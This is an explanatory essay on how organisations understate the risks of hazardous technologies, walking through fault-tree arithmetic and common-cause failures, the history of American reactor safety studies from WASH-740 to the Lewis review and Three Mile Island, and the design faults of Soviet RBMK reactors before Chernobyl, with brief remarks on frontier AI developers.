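# How institutions understate the risks of hazardous technologies, from reactors to frontier AI

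## What an official risk estimate is and where pressure enters it

An official risk estimate is a statement, usually numerical, of how likely a hazardous technology is to cause a serious accident and how much harm the accident would do. Regulators rely on such estimates when they license a reactor, as do space agencies when they decide whether to launch a crew. The organisation with the data and engineers to make the estimate is often the one that wants to build or run the technology. It knows more about the danger than outsiders do, and it could lose the project if the estimate is high. The same arrangement appears in the American reactor studies of the 1950s, Soviet nuclear power, the space shuttle, hazardous laboratory experiments, the Fukushima plant and two aircraft programmes. Since 2023 it has also appeared at the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose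 AI models at a given time.

A risk estimate can prove too low without anybody having lied. The people who made it may have lacked data, trusted their own engineering too much, or deliberately lowered the number to get a project approved. An outsider who sees only the final figure usually cannot tell which.

### Estimating an accident that has never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a system will fail badly by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to failure. Engineers use it for reactors because a country with thirty reactors and no meltdown has no record of past accidents from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with car crashes. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are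 the consequences? The NRC published the original Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA, in 1975.

The analyst starts by listing paths to disaster. Each begins with an upset, such as the loss of outside electricity, and continues through the safeguards that would then have to fail. The disaster may never have happened, but pumps have stalled, valves have stuck and operators have misread dials. The analyst gives each event on a path a probability, using operating records where they exist and expert judgement where they do not, and combines the probabilities along each path. Finally, the analyst states how uncertain the result is and gives a figure. For reactors, the usual unit is accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

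Somebody then compares that figure with a limit. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, describes how this works in oil and gas. Assessors often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten and place each risk on a grid of likelihood against severity. The largest single risk that companies routinely accept is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. They schedule repairs for a risk somewhat above that limit and may shut the plant for one far above it, so moving a risk by one square may save or cost a company a great deal of money.

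For the combining step, analysts use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks one failure down into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers used fault trees in the Minuteman missile programme before the nuclear industry adopted them. A guide from the NRC describes two kinds of logic gate that connect the branches. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the larger one, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. An OR gate is used when any one of the failures would be enough, and the analyst can add their probabilities if they are small.

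### Two pumps

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core when the main cooling stops. The top of the tree is labelled "no backup cooling". An AND gate below it connects two events, "pump A fails" and "pump B fails". Test records show that each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in every 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, times they are needed.

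Now suppose that one crew services both pumps and makes the same mistake on each. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Because one event disables several safeguards at once, they can't simply multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities. Say that 5% of pump failures have a shared cause. The tree now needs an OR gate at the top, because backup cooling can fail in two ways. A shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The pumps can also fail separately, with probability 0.00095 × 0.00095, or a little under one in a million. The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the first answer.

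Both fault trees describe the same pumps and use the same test records. An engineer could defend the first tree's assumption of independence to a committee, since each pump has its own motor and power supply. Yet that assumption changed the estimate by a factor of fifty. A reviewer could not query it as a number in the first tree, because it appears there only as a missing branch.

Adding more pumps does not help much. With three independent pumps, the calculated risk drops to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the risk stays at about 5 in 100,000. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, explains in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that duplication cannot reduce the total risk below the common-cause probability. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure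 Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report a much lower figure for motor-driven pumps in American nuclear plants, 1.07% for a pair, but the comparison is rough because they count failure events rather than failures of single pumps.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both pumps fail, per demand | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
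| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1.07% (Ma and colleagues) | about 1 in 86,000 | 12 times |
| 5% (the example above) | about 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 10% (Jones) | about 1 in 10,000 | 101 times |

Even the 1.07% is less certain than it looks. When Ma and colleagues used the same operating data but replaced a general statistical starting point with one specific to the type of component, the estimates for pumps and several other kinds of equipment fell by 10% to 70%. New data are also becoming scarcer. The NRC's database recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The plants have presumably improved, but analysts now have fewer events to count and must settle more by judgement, which is where an interested party has the most room to influence the estimate.

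### Six places where pressure can act

Suppose the plant's owner needs the risk from the two pumps to look small. The people who commission, write or publish the estimate can make the risk look small in six ways, several of which don't change the arithmetic.

An institution can protect a project from an unwelcome risk estimate by withholding the study from outsiders or, more thoroughly, by no longer calculating the risk. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on qualitative methods, which can find many faults but don't produce an overall probability to compare with a limit.

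They can leave hazards out of the analysis. The tree above has no branch for floods. If the main cooling fails once in ten years, the tree with the 5% share gives a loss of all cooling about once in 200,000 reactor-years. A flood that disables the main cooling and both pumps once in 10,000 years would cause that loss twenty times as often as all the failures in the tree. An analyst may have good reasons to study equipment failures alone, and may say so in the report, but the result understates the risk if someone quotes it as the risk of the whole plant.

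The choice of inputs gives them a third opening. Respectable sources support both a 1% share and a 10% share, so whoever prefers the lower figure can justify it with a citation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives an example from banking. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran an internal stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The paper also warns that organisations accept low failure probabilities from components' own manufacturers, multiply them together and then stop thinking about them.

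They can understate the uncertainty. Given the spread of shares in the table, an honest summary would put the chance of losing both pumps between 1 in 86,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand. Reporting only "1 in 20,000" isn't false, but it keeps readers from seeing whether the limit lies inside the range. Even the full range doesn't account for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

Officials can reclassify the hazard. As Bartel describes it, early American reactor regulation required designers to provide for "credible" accidents. Designers had to plan for a loss of outside power but could ignore a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible. Regulators have to draw such a line somewhere, since nobody can guard against everything. But when an official reclassifies a hazard as not credible, designers no longer have to guard against it, and there is much less reason to calculate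 its probability.

Institutions can also keep warnings from the people who make the estimate. The mechanic who knows that both pumps have had the wrong grease since spring may never meet the analyst choosing between 1% and 5%. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with a culture of "no bad news", where staff learn to keep problems to themselves, especially problems without a ready solution. Unlike the other routes, this one can leave the figure far too low even when the analyst is honest and the calculation is correct. It may happen without any instruction from above.

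An outside regulator should catch understated risks, but it may instead serve the industry it is meant to supervise, which is called regulatory capture. This need not involve bribes. A regulator may depend on the industry for its data and future staff, and come to see most questions as the industry does. A regulator can also have conflicting duties from the start. US law required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power, until Congress abolished the commission in 1974 because the two duties conflicted.

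### What the manager stands to lose

A manager's career can benefit from silence about a reactor's true risk. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year. A manager who runs it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, of facing the accident. A manager who reports the true risk is certain to face consequences within months, such as an expensive refit, a hostile hearing or perhaps a shutdown. Even if an accident would do a hundred times as much damage to the manager's career as the report, silence is still better for that career, because the expected damage is 0.5% of 100, or half the damage from reporting. The accident would have to be two hundred times as bad for the two to be equal.

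Everyone else faces the combined risk from all the plants. If a hundred plants carry the same risk and each manager reasons this way, the chance of at least one accident in those five years is about 39%.

Experience will not correct the managers quickly either. Five accident-free years are 99.5% likely if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per year and almost certain if it is the claimed one in a million, so they provide almost no evidence about which figure is right. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 accident-free years, at one plant or spread over many similar ones.

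The example leaves out conscience, criminal law and the fact that managers often live near their plants, all of which discourage managers from understating risk. It doesn't show that managers will lie. But the pressure is real. The former ExxonMobil assessor in the MIRI essay says companies will typically try every option, often including motivated reasoning, before they accept a rating that would force a full shutdown.

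Swiss nuclear waste shows the same mismatch over a longer period. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, explains that Swiss reactor operators must forecast the cost of decommissioning and disposal every five years, and that their payments into state-controlled funds are based on this forecast. The true cost will emerge decades after the last plant has closed, when the owners will probably no longer exist in their present form, and the law leaves any shortfall to the public. The authorities do review the forecast, and they raised the total in the operators' 2016 cost study slightly.

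### Error, optimism or misrepresentation

The Oxford study sorts the causes of low estimates into three groups. The first is error or bad luck. The second is optimism, when planners sincerely expect a project to go better than the record of similar projects justifies. The third is strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understatement of costs or risks to win approval. For this third cause, the study draws on the planning scholars Martin Wachs (1989) and Bent Flyvbjerg (2005).

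Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as a profession learns. In the study's data on nuclear projects, 96% ran over budget, with a median overrun of 67% and an average of 134%, and the overruns did not decline over time. The study concludes that error does not explain the pattern. That seems broadly right, but projects with accidentally low estimates are more likely to win approval than those with accidentally high ones, so a sample of built projects will lean towards overruns even if every forecaster was honest. This selection effect could explain part of the 96%, though it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

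Separating optimism from misrepresentation is harder, since both produce low figures. The study treats optimism as the better explanation where political and organisational pressure is weak, and misrepresentation as more plausible where it is strong. That is a presumption about motive. Firmer evidence would come from inside the organisation, such as the same people giving a higher figure in private than in public, lowering their estimates when approval depended on them, or changing an assumption after an unwelcome result without new data to justify it. The Silicon Valley Bank episode looks like a case of the last, though a risk department can also sincerely conclude that its model was too pessimistic.

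Accident estimates are harder to check than budgets. Hundreds of finished nuclear projects can be compared with their cost forecasts, but there have been only a handful of major accidents. One accident at a plant with a stated risk of one in a million is strong evidence that the figure was wrong, but investigators need memos, drafts and testimony to find out why.

### Estimates that are too high

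Opponents of a technology want a high risk estimate, and firms that sell safety equipment or agencies seeking larger budgets may want one too. The client for the Oxford study had such an interest. The Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, a Swiss energy foundation, commissioned the study after calling for the safety surcharge on the waste estimate to rise from 30% to 100%. The consultants recommended adding 67% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 202% for an 80% chance. The foundation's interest does not make those figures wrong. The study sets out its method and lists the projects it examined, so a sceptic can challenge the choice of comparison.

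Inflated accident estimates are hard to refute for the same reason as deflated ones. Decades without an accident would not disprove a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The MIRI essay needs the same caution. It takes a 5–10% chance of human extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, since there are no past cases to count, and it argues that nobody should build superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. Its author also wrote in December 2025 that he knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

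## The first reactor accident probabilities in the United States, 1957 to 1979

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so a high accident estimate would hurt the industry it was building up, and a low one that proved wrong would discredit the AEC as a regulator. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, also leaned towards nuclear power, and no other committee seriously challenged its control of the subject until 1970.

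The AEC's safety advisers had a reassuring accident probability in mind before anyone had calculated one. In 1950 they were worried about the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian Wellock (2021), reports that the advisers wrote that it would settle their concerns if somebody could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford, tried to show this. In 1953 its statistics director there proposed to examine each small malfunction in the chain leading to a disaster and combine the results, much as a PRA does. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. According to Bartel, this was partly because the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know the statistics.

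### A poll of experts

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, and the Joint Committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculations for the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, which assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. In the worst case, the reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building meant to hold in radioactivity, failed. Brookhaven estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimate of injuries as 43,000.

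Brookhaven had no method for calculating how likely this was, so the AEC polled experts. It described the probability as "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody knew or would ever know the exact value. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could work one out. The published range therefore came only from experts who thought the probability could be estimated.

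That was an honest way to report a guess, since the caveat stood beside the number. But people kept repeating the number after they had dropped the caveat. By the early 1970s, Wellock writes, "one in a million" was a familiar saying among regulators, who expected any proper study to confirm it.

### An update that the AEC did not publish

WASH-740 became popular with opponents of nuclear power, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC for a new version. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned the committee that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give even larger consequences. A committee member reasoned that new containment buildings and safety systems would lead to a more favourable result. As Pittman had warned, the worst case rose, to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, because larger reactors hold more radioactive material.

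The AEC then looked for a probability to set beside these figures. It hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, which had so little operating data that it could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Reactors might have been far safer than this upper limit. If the true rate had been at the limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have had two major accidents a year.

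Another estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the reactor's systems. It gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, so the highest was 100 million times the lowest. Bartel attributes this range to the contractor as well. Even at the highest probability, a reactor would average one accident in 100 million years of operation. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless. According to Bartel, the AEC understood that much of the error came from the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

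The AEC told the Joint Committee that the consequences had grown with the size of the reactors, but it did not publish the update. Bartel gives two reasons, the flaws in the work and its likely effect on public relations, and both were real. The staff did not believe the reassuring probabilities, and the AEC did not use them to make the consequences look harmless, as a purely promotional agency might have done. But it still withheld from the public a worst case more than ten times as deadly as the published one, while it was licensing the larger reactors to which that worst case applied.

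The AEC was less careful a few years later. A 1970 law required it to write statements describing the environmental effects of new plants. It left the most severe accidents out of these statements because it judged that their probability was 10⁻⁸ and that they were therefore not credible. Its own staff had earlier dismissed a range of estimates with 10⁻⁸ at its pessimistic end. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support the figure with something better than judgement.

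### One in 400 trillion

Until 1966, designers could argue that the containment would hold even a melted core. That year, reviewers of two large new plants realised that the molten fuel might break through. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that defenders of reactor safety could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable. The probability of a disaster now mattered a great deal to the companies that sold reactors.

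Estimates differed widely in a dispute over emergency shutdown. After a disturbance such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system, automatic equipment pushes control rods into the reactor to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that each plant has such a disturbance about once a year. He estimated that the shutdown equipment fails about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year. His estimate allowed for single causes that disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

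GE claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a disturbance were less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher. Multiplying the probabilities of five 1-in-1,000 failures, as if they were independent, is enough to give a figure as low as GE's. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called the estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities".

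All four American reactor makers argued that they need not design for a failed shutdown because it was not a credible event. GE's engineers may have believed their figure. The company had pressed the AEC to take probabilities seriously and had argued, correctly, that the official list of design accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into large ones. But the figure itself was wrong. Independent experts found it absurd, and GE had a direct interest in the matter.

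The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down for the first time an informal goal that a major accident should have a probability of no more than one in a million, and any single type of accident no more than one in ten million. No operating record could confirm that reactors met the second limit, because confirming it would take about 30 million accident-free reactor-years.

### What officials hoped WASH-1400 would do

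In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked for the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, which made no progress for lack of staff. By early 1972 the agency had lost a court case over its environmental reviews in a harshly worded ruling, opponents at its hearings on emergency cooling were accusing it of silencing a dissenter on its staff, and some in Congress wanted to break it up. That March it turned to an outsider for the study, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hanauer, who recruited him, wondered whether they should dare to attempt it before they knew how. Rasmussen warned him that the results would be imprecise.

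Tom Murley, an AEC staff member assigned to help Rasmussen, kept a notebook of what the agency's leaders said in private. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, expected it to show that existing designs were grossly conservative. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the failed update, did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities, and joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. Ramey also had the staff add a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones such as cars, aeroplanes and lifts. This section later became the executive summary.

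The commissioners agreed to the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. He had done little fault-tree work by then, so the estimate was mostly judgement. They also had a practical reason to proceed, since a lawyer for antinuclear groups was threatening to sue to obtain the old update, and the AEC had decided it would have to release the figure of 45,000 deaths anyway. That September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

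These notes show that officials wanted a low estimate and expected to get one. They do not show anyone telling Rasmussen what to find.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen directed the work part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day. Sixty people spent three years and about $4 million on it. They examined two plants in detail, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, one of each main American reactor type.

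For each plant, the team drew the possible paths to an accident as event trees, which branch at each safety system depending on whether it works. It used fault trees and data on pumps, valves, maintenance mistakes and operator errors to estimate the chance that each system would fail. It then estimated deaths and damage from 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

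The August 1974 draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of an accident at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final version, published by the NRC in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 each year across the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by 1980. The per-reactor figure was fifty times the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. Designers had prepared for large pipe breaks, but the largest contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

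The estimated consequences were much milder than in WASH-740. The team expected a typical core melt to kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated the probability of an accident with ten or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and that of its worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at about 1 in a billion. These estimates gave officials the reassurance they had hoped for about the danger to the public.

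The executive summary presented this reassurance through comparisons. It rated large non-nuclear accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill many people, and gave these figures for events that kill 1,000 or more:

| Event in the United States | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 50 years |
| Explosion | 120 years |
| Fire | 200 years |
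| Release of toxic gas | 1,000 years |
| Air crash | 2,000 years |
| Meteorite striking a populated area | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1,000,000 years |

Hurricanes and earthquakes have a long historical record, while the reactor figure came from a new kind of calculation about an event that had never occurred. The table in the summary listed them side by side as though they were equally well known. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction. Dixy Lee Ray, by then the AEC's chairman, had already gone further when she presented the first results to Congress. She compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice, though poker odds are known exactly.

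The graphs also included only people who died soon after the accident. According to the summary's tables, an accident expected once in a million reactor-years would cause about 170 latent cancers a year for decades. It would cause fewer than ten early deaths, so it would barely have appeared on the graphs. The summary disclosed the cancers in a later table, which compared them with the 17,000 cancers the exposed population would have in a normal year.

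The AEC's regulatory staff had noticed the problem with the uncertainties a year before publication. In their comments on the draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974), they agreed that the risk was very low and thought the estimated core-melt frequency was "substantially higher than reality". But they objected that the team had asserted the uncertainty in its final risk figures without showing a calculation. They also thought the team had dismissed severe earthquakes too quickly and had made the accident probabilities too low by about a factor of two by using medians instead of means.

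The new NRC published the final report in October 1975, after Congress had split the AEC. The NRC's chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work".

### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, was troubled that supporters of the Price-Anderson Act had used the study to help renew the act. He asked for a more honest summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

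Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the core-melt probability calculated by Rasmussen's team was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions and could not tell which outweighed the other. Rasmussen's team had probably understated the risk by treating common-cause failures inadequately, and perhaps by missing some accidents altogether. Lewis and colleagues were also not persuaded that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. But the team had pushed its estimate up by using cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and by leaving out operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.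 Operating experience could not settle the matter. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, two hundred times Rasmussen's figure.

The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, which they thought described the report poorly, understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty in their probability, and had lent itself to misuse. Harold Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the study. The reviewers also found the peer review inadequate, partly because the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could not trace its calculations.

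Yet they called the study a conscientious and honest effort, judged its method sound, and wanted the NRC to use that method much more. One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

The NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement on 18 January in which the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. They no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, and they told the staff to send out copies only with the Lewis review attached. They also supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

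The harm done by the overconfidence is harder to judge. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, not the physicist of the same surname, sent a licensing appeal board a staff survey of decisions that had relied on the study. The staff found many mentions of the study but only three matters that needed reconsidering. They conceded that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties, and noted a colleague's argument that relying on the study had led to faulty decisions.

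### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam system stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed it closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators misread the situation and turned off the main pumps. Little radioactivity reached the public.

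The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked among the main dangers. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving that finding enough weight in its research or its rules. After the accident, investigators called for more risk assessment, and the NRC slowly began using it again. Murley recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the January statement had "a chilling effect" on the staff.

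The accident is weaker evidence about the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%. At a rate five times higher, the upper limit of the team's stated uncertainty, it was about 7%. So the accident suggests the estimate was too low, but one event cannot prove it. The later count of core melts, through Fukushima, is a better test.

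The nuclear industry thought the figure too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written for the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity companies' research body, concluded that the study's numbers could be too optimistic by less than a factor of 4 and were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. Dividing the core-melt figure by 12 gives a likeliest value of about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, which implies a 1 in 800 chance of a melt within the first 300 reactor-years. Three Mile Island is strong evidence against that estimate. But the same analysts, whose client had an interest in defending the study, found its error bars too small by a factor of 13, and the Lewis review agreed that they were too small.

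### The number and the confidence in it

Even the study's opponents did not say it had been slanted on purpose when they were asked in January 1979. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, said that the AEC had badly needed a report showing reactors to be safe and had got one. He added that such things can happen "consciously or unconsciously" and that he did not think the study was dishonest. Udall, who had asked for the review, saw signs that the AEC had commissioned the study hoping for a favourable answer, but he thought Rasmussen's work was conscientious.

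The AEC had hoped for a core-melt probability of one in a million, yet it published a draft that gave about 1 in 17,000 and pointed to weaknesses that few people had expected. The NRC's final report gave a similar figure, 1 in 20,000. The distortion was in the confidence attached to the numbers, and it required no falsified calculations. Rasmussen had warned at the start that the result would be imprecise, but the summary, which the public and policy makers read most, put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five. The AEC's leaders had planned to compare reactor risks with everyday risks before they had any results, and the summary kept that comparison even after the agency's own staff had questioned the stated uncertainty.

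## Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl: known faults and a stated one in 10,000 years

*Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii, 1986), an admiring article about the Chernobyl plant and its town, appeared two months before the disaster, in the February issue of Soviet Life, an English-language magazine published by the Soviet embassy in Washington. Rylskii asked Ukraine's minister of power, Vitalii Skliarov, how safe it was to build nuclear plants close to big cities, and Skliarov answered that the odds of a meltdown were "one in 10,000 years". On 26 April one of the plant's four reactors exploded. *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986), an early report in Time magazine, repeated the minister's figure to a much larger audience.

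Skliarov gave no analysis to support the figure and did not say whether it applied to one reactor, one plant or the whole country. There may have been no calculation behind it. In *Chernobyl*, a review of the accident's causes, the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson list the lack of a full safety analysis, including a probabilistic one, among the failures of Soviet regulation.

If Skliarov meant one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, his estimate was twice the American Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000, so it was not unusually reassuring. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type named from the Russian initials for "high-power channel reactor". According to Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*, 15 of them were running in April 1986, and the first had entered commercial service in November 1974. If all 15 had run since then, they would have accumulated about 172 reactor-years, and his estimate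 would imply a 1.7% chance of a meltdown by the time of the accident. Most started later, so the implied chance was lower, about 0.9% if the start dates were evenly spread. If Skliarov meant one meltdown in 10,000 years for the whole country, it was about 0.1%.

Each of these results is evidence against the figure but, as with Three Mile Island, a single accident can't settle whether it was wrong. Stronger evidence comes from what the reactor's designers had already learned by February 1986.

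Most of that evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted two Soviet investigations. N. A. Shteynberg chaired one for the Soviet nuclear regulator in 1990 and 1991. His commission had hindsight, and a regulator has its own reasons to blame designers, but the commission cited dated letters and technical reports.

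### More steam, more power

The core of an RBMK is a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. Nearly 1,700 vertical tubes run through it, each holding uranium fuel. Water flows up the tubes, boils, and supplies the steam that drives the turbines. The graphite slows down neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The water removes heat and also absorbs some neutrons.

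Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. When more of the water boils, more neutrons are left to split uranium, so the power rises, and the extra heat boils more water. Engineers call the bubbles voids and measure this effect with the void coefficient, which is positive if steam raises the power. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so a loss of water weakens the chain reaction.

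Other effects push the opposite way. Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, for example, and in normal running this was enough to keep an RBMK stable. But the void coefficient changed as the fuel aged. A new core contained about 200 extra absorbing rods, and the operators removed most of them over time to make up for the uranium that had been used. The chief designer's institute recorded what happened to the void coefficient at three reactors, in reports dated 1977 and 1980:

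| Reactor | New core | After most absorbers had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22β | +5.1β |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16β | +4.9β |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38β | +5.3β |

The unit, β, is the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after uranium splits. This delay makes a reactor slow enough to control. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction is growing, and once it exceeds 1β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, too fast for any machinery to stop it. With an effect of +5β, an RBMK that lost its water could therefore go out of control.

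The designers had told the authorities something different. The IAEA's advisers write that the design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, both for a new core and for steady running. The Shteynberg commission, in a slightly different account, found that the designers had foreseen a high positive value in steady running, a result of burning the fuel for longer to save money. But they had calculated that if a large pipe broke and all the water turned to steam, the effect would become negative and the reactor would shut itself down, so they did not study how to shut it down after such a leak. Calculations from 1980 onwards put the effect at +5β instead.

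The designers had no calculations of the void coefficient below half of full power, and they did not restrict operation at low power.

### Shutdown rods that first added power

In an emergency, operators pressed a button that sent rods down into the core. Each rod had a section of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and below it a 4.5-metre section of graphite called a displacer. When an operator pulled the boron out of the core, the graphite took its place and kept out water, which would also have absorbed neutrons. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water at each end of the graphite.

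When such a rod started to descend, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core grew stronger. The boron was just entering at the top, where it might have little effect. Engineers call this fault the positive scram effect, after the term for an emergency shutdown. The boron overcame the effect as the rod went deeper, but full insertion took 18 seconds.

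The fault did little harm if enough rods were already partly inserted, with their boron close to active fuel. Operators monitored the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorption still available in the core as an equivalent number of rods. Soviet researchers calculated after the accident that a scram would weaken the reaction strongly from the start with a margin of 30 rods, but only weakly for the first six seconds with 15, the lowest margin the rules normally allowed. With a margin of 7, a scram would strengthen the reaction for the first eight seconds. Chernobyl's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, had assured Soviet Life that the automatic systems would shut down the reactor "in a matter of seconds".

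Skliarov told the same magazine that three independent lines of safety protected the plants. In practice, several protections depended on the same control rods. Operators used the rods to adjust the power from hour to hour, the plant relied on them for emergency shutdown, and the number left in the core affected the void coefficient. If operators pulled out too many, an emergency shutdown took longer and could raise the power at first, and steam in the core increased the power more. One mistake could therefore weaken several protections at once, a common-cause failure of the kind the American analysts had found hard to estimate.

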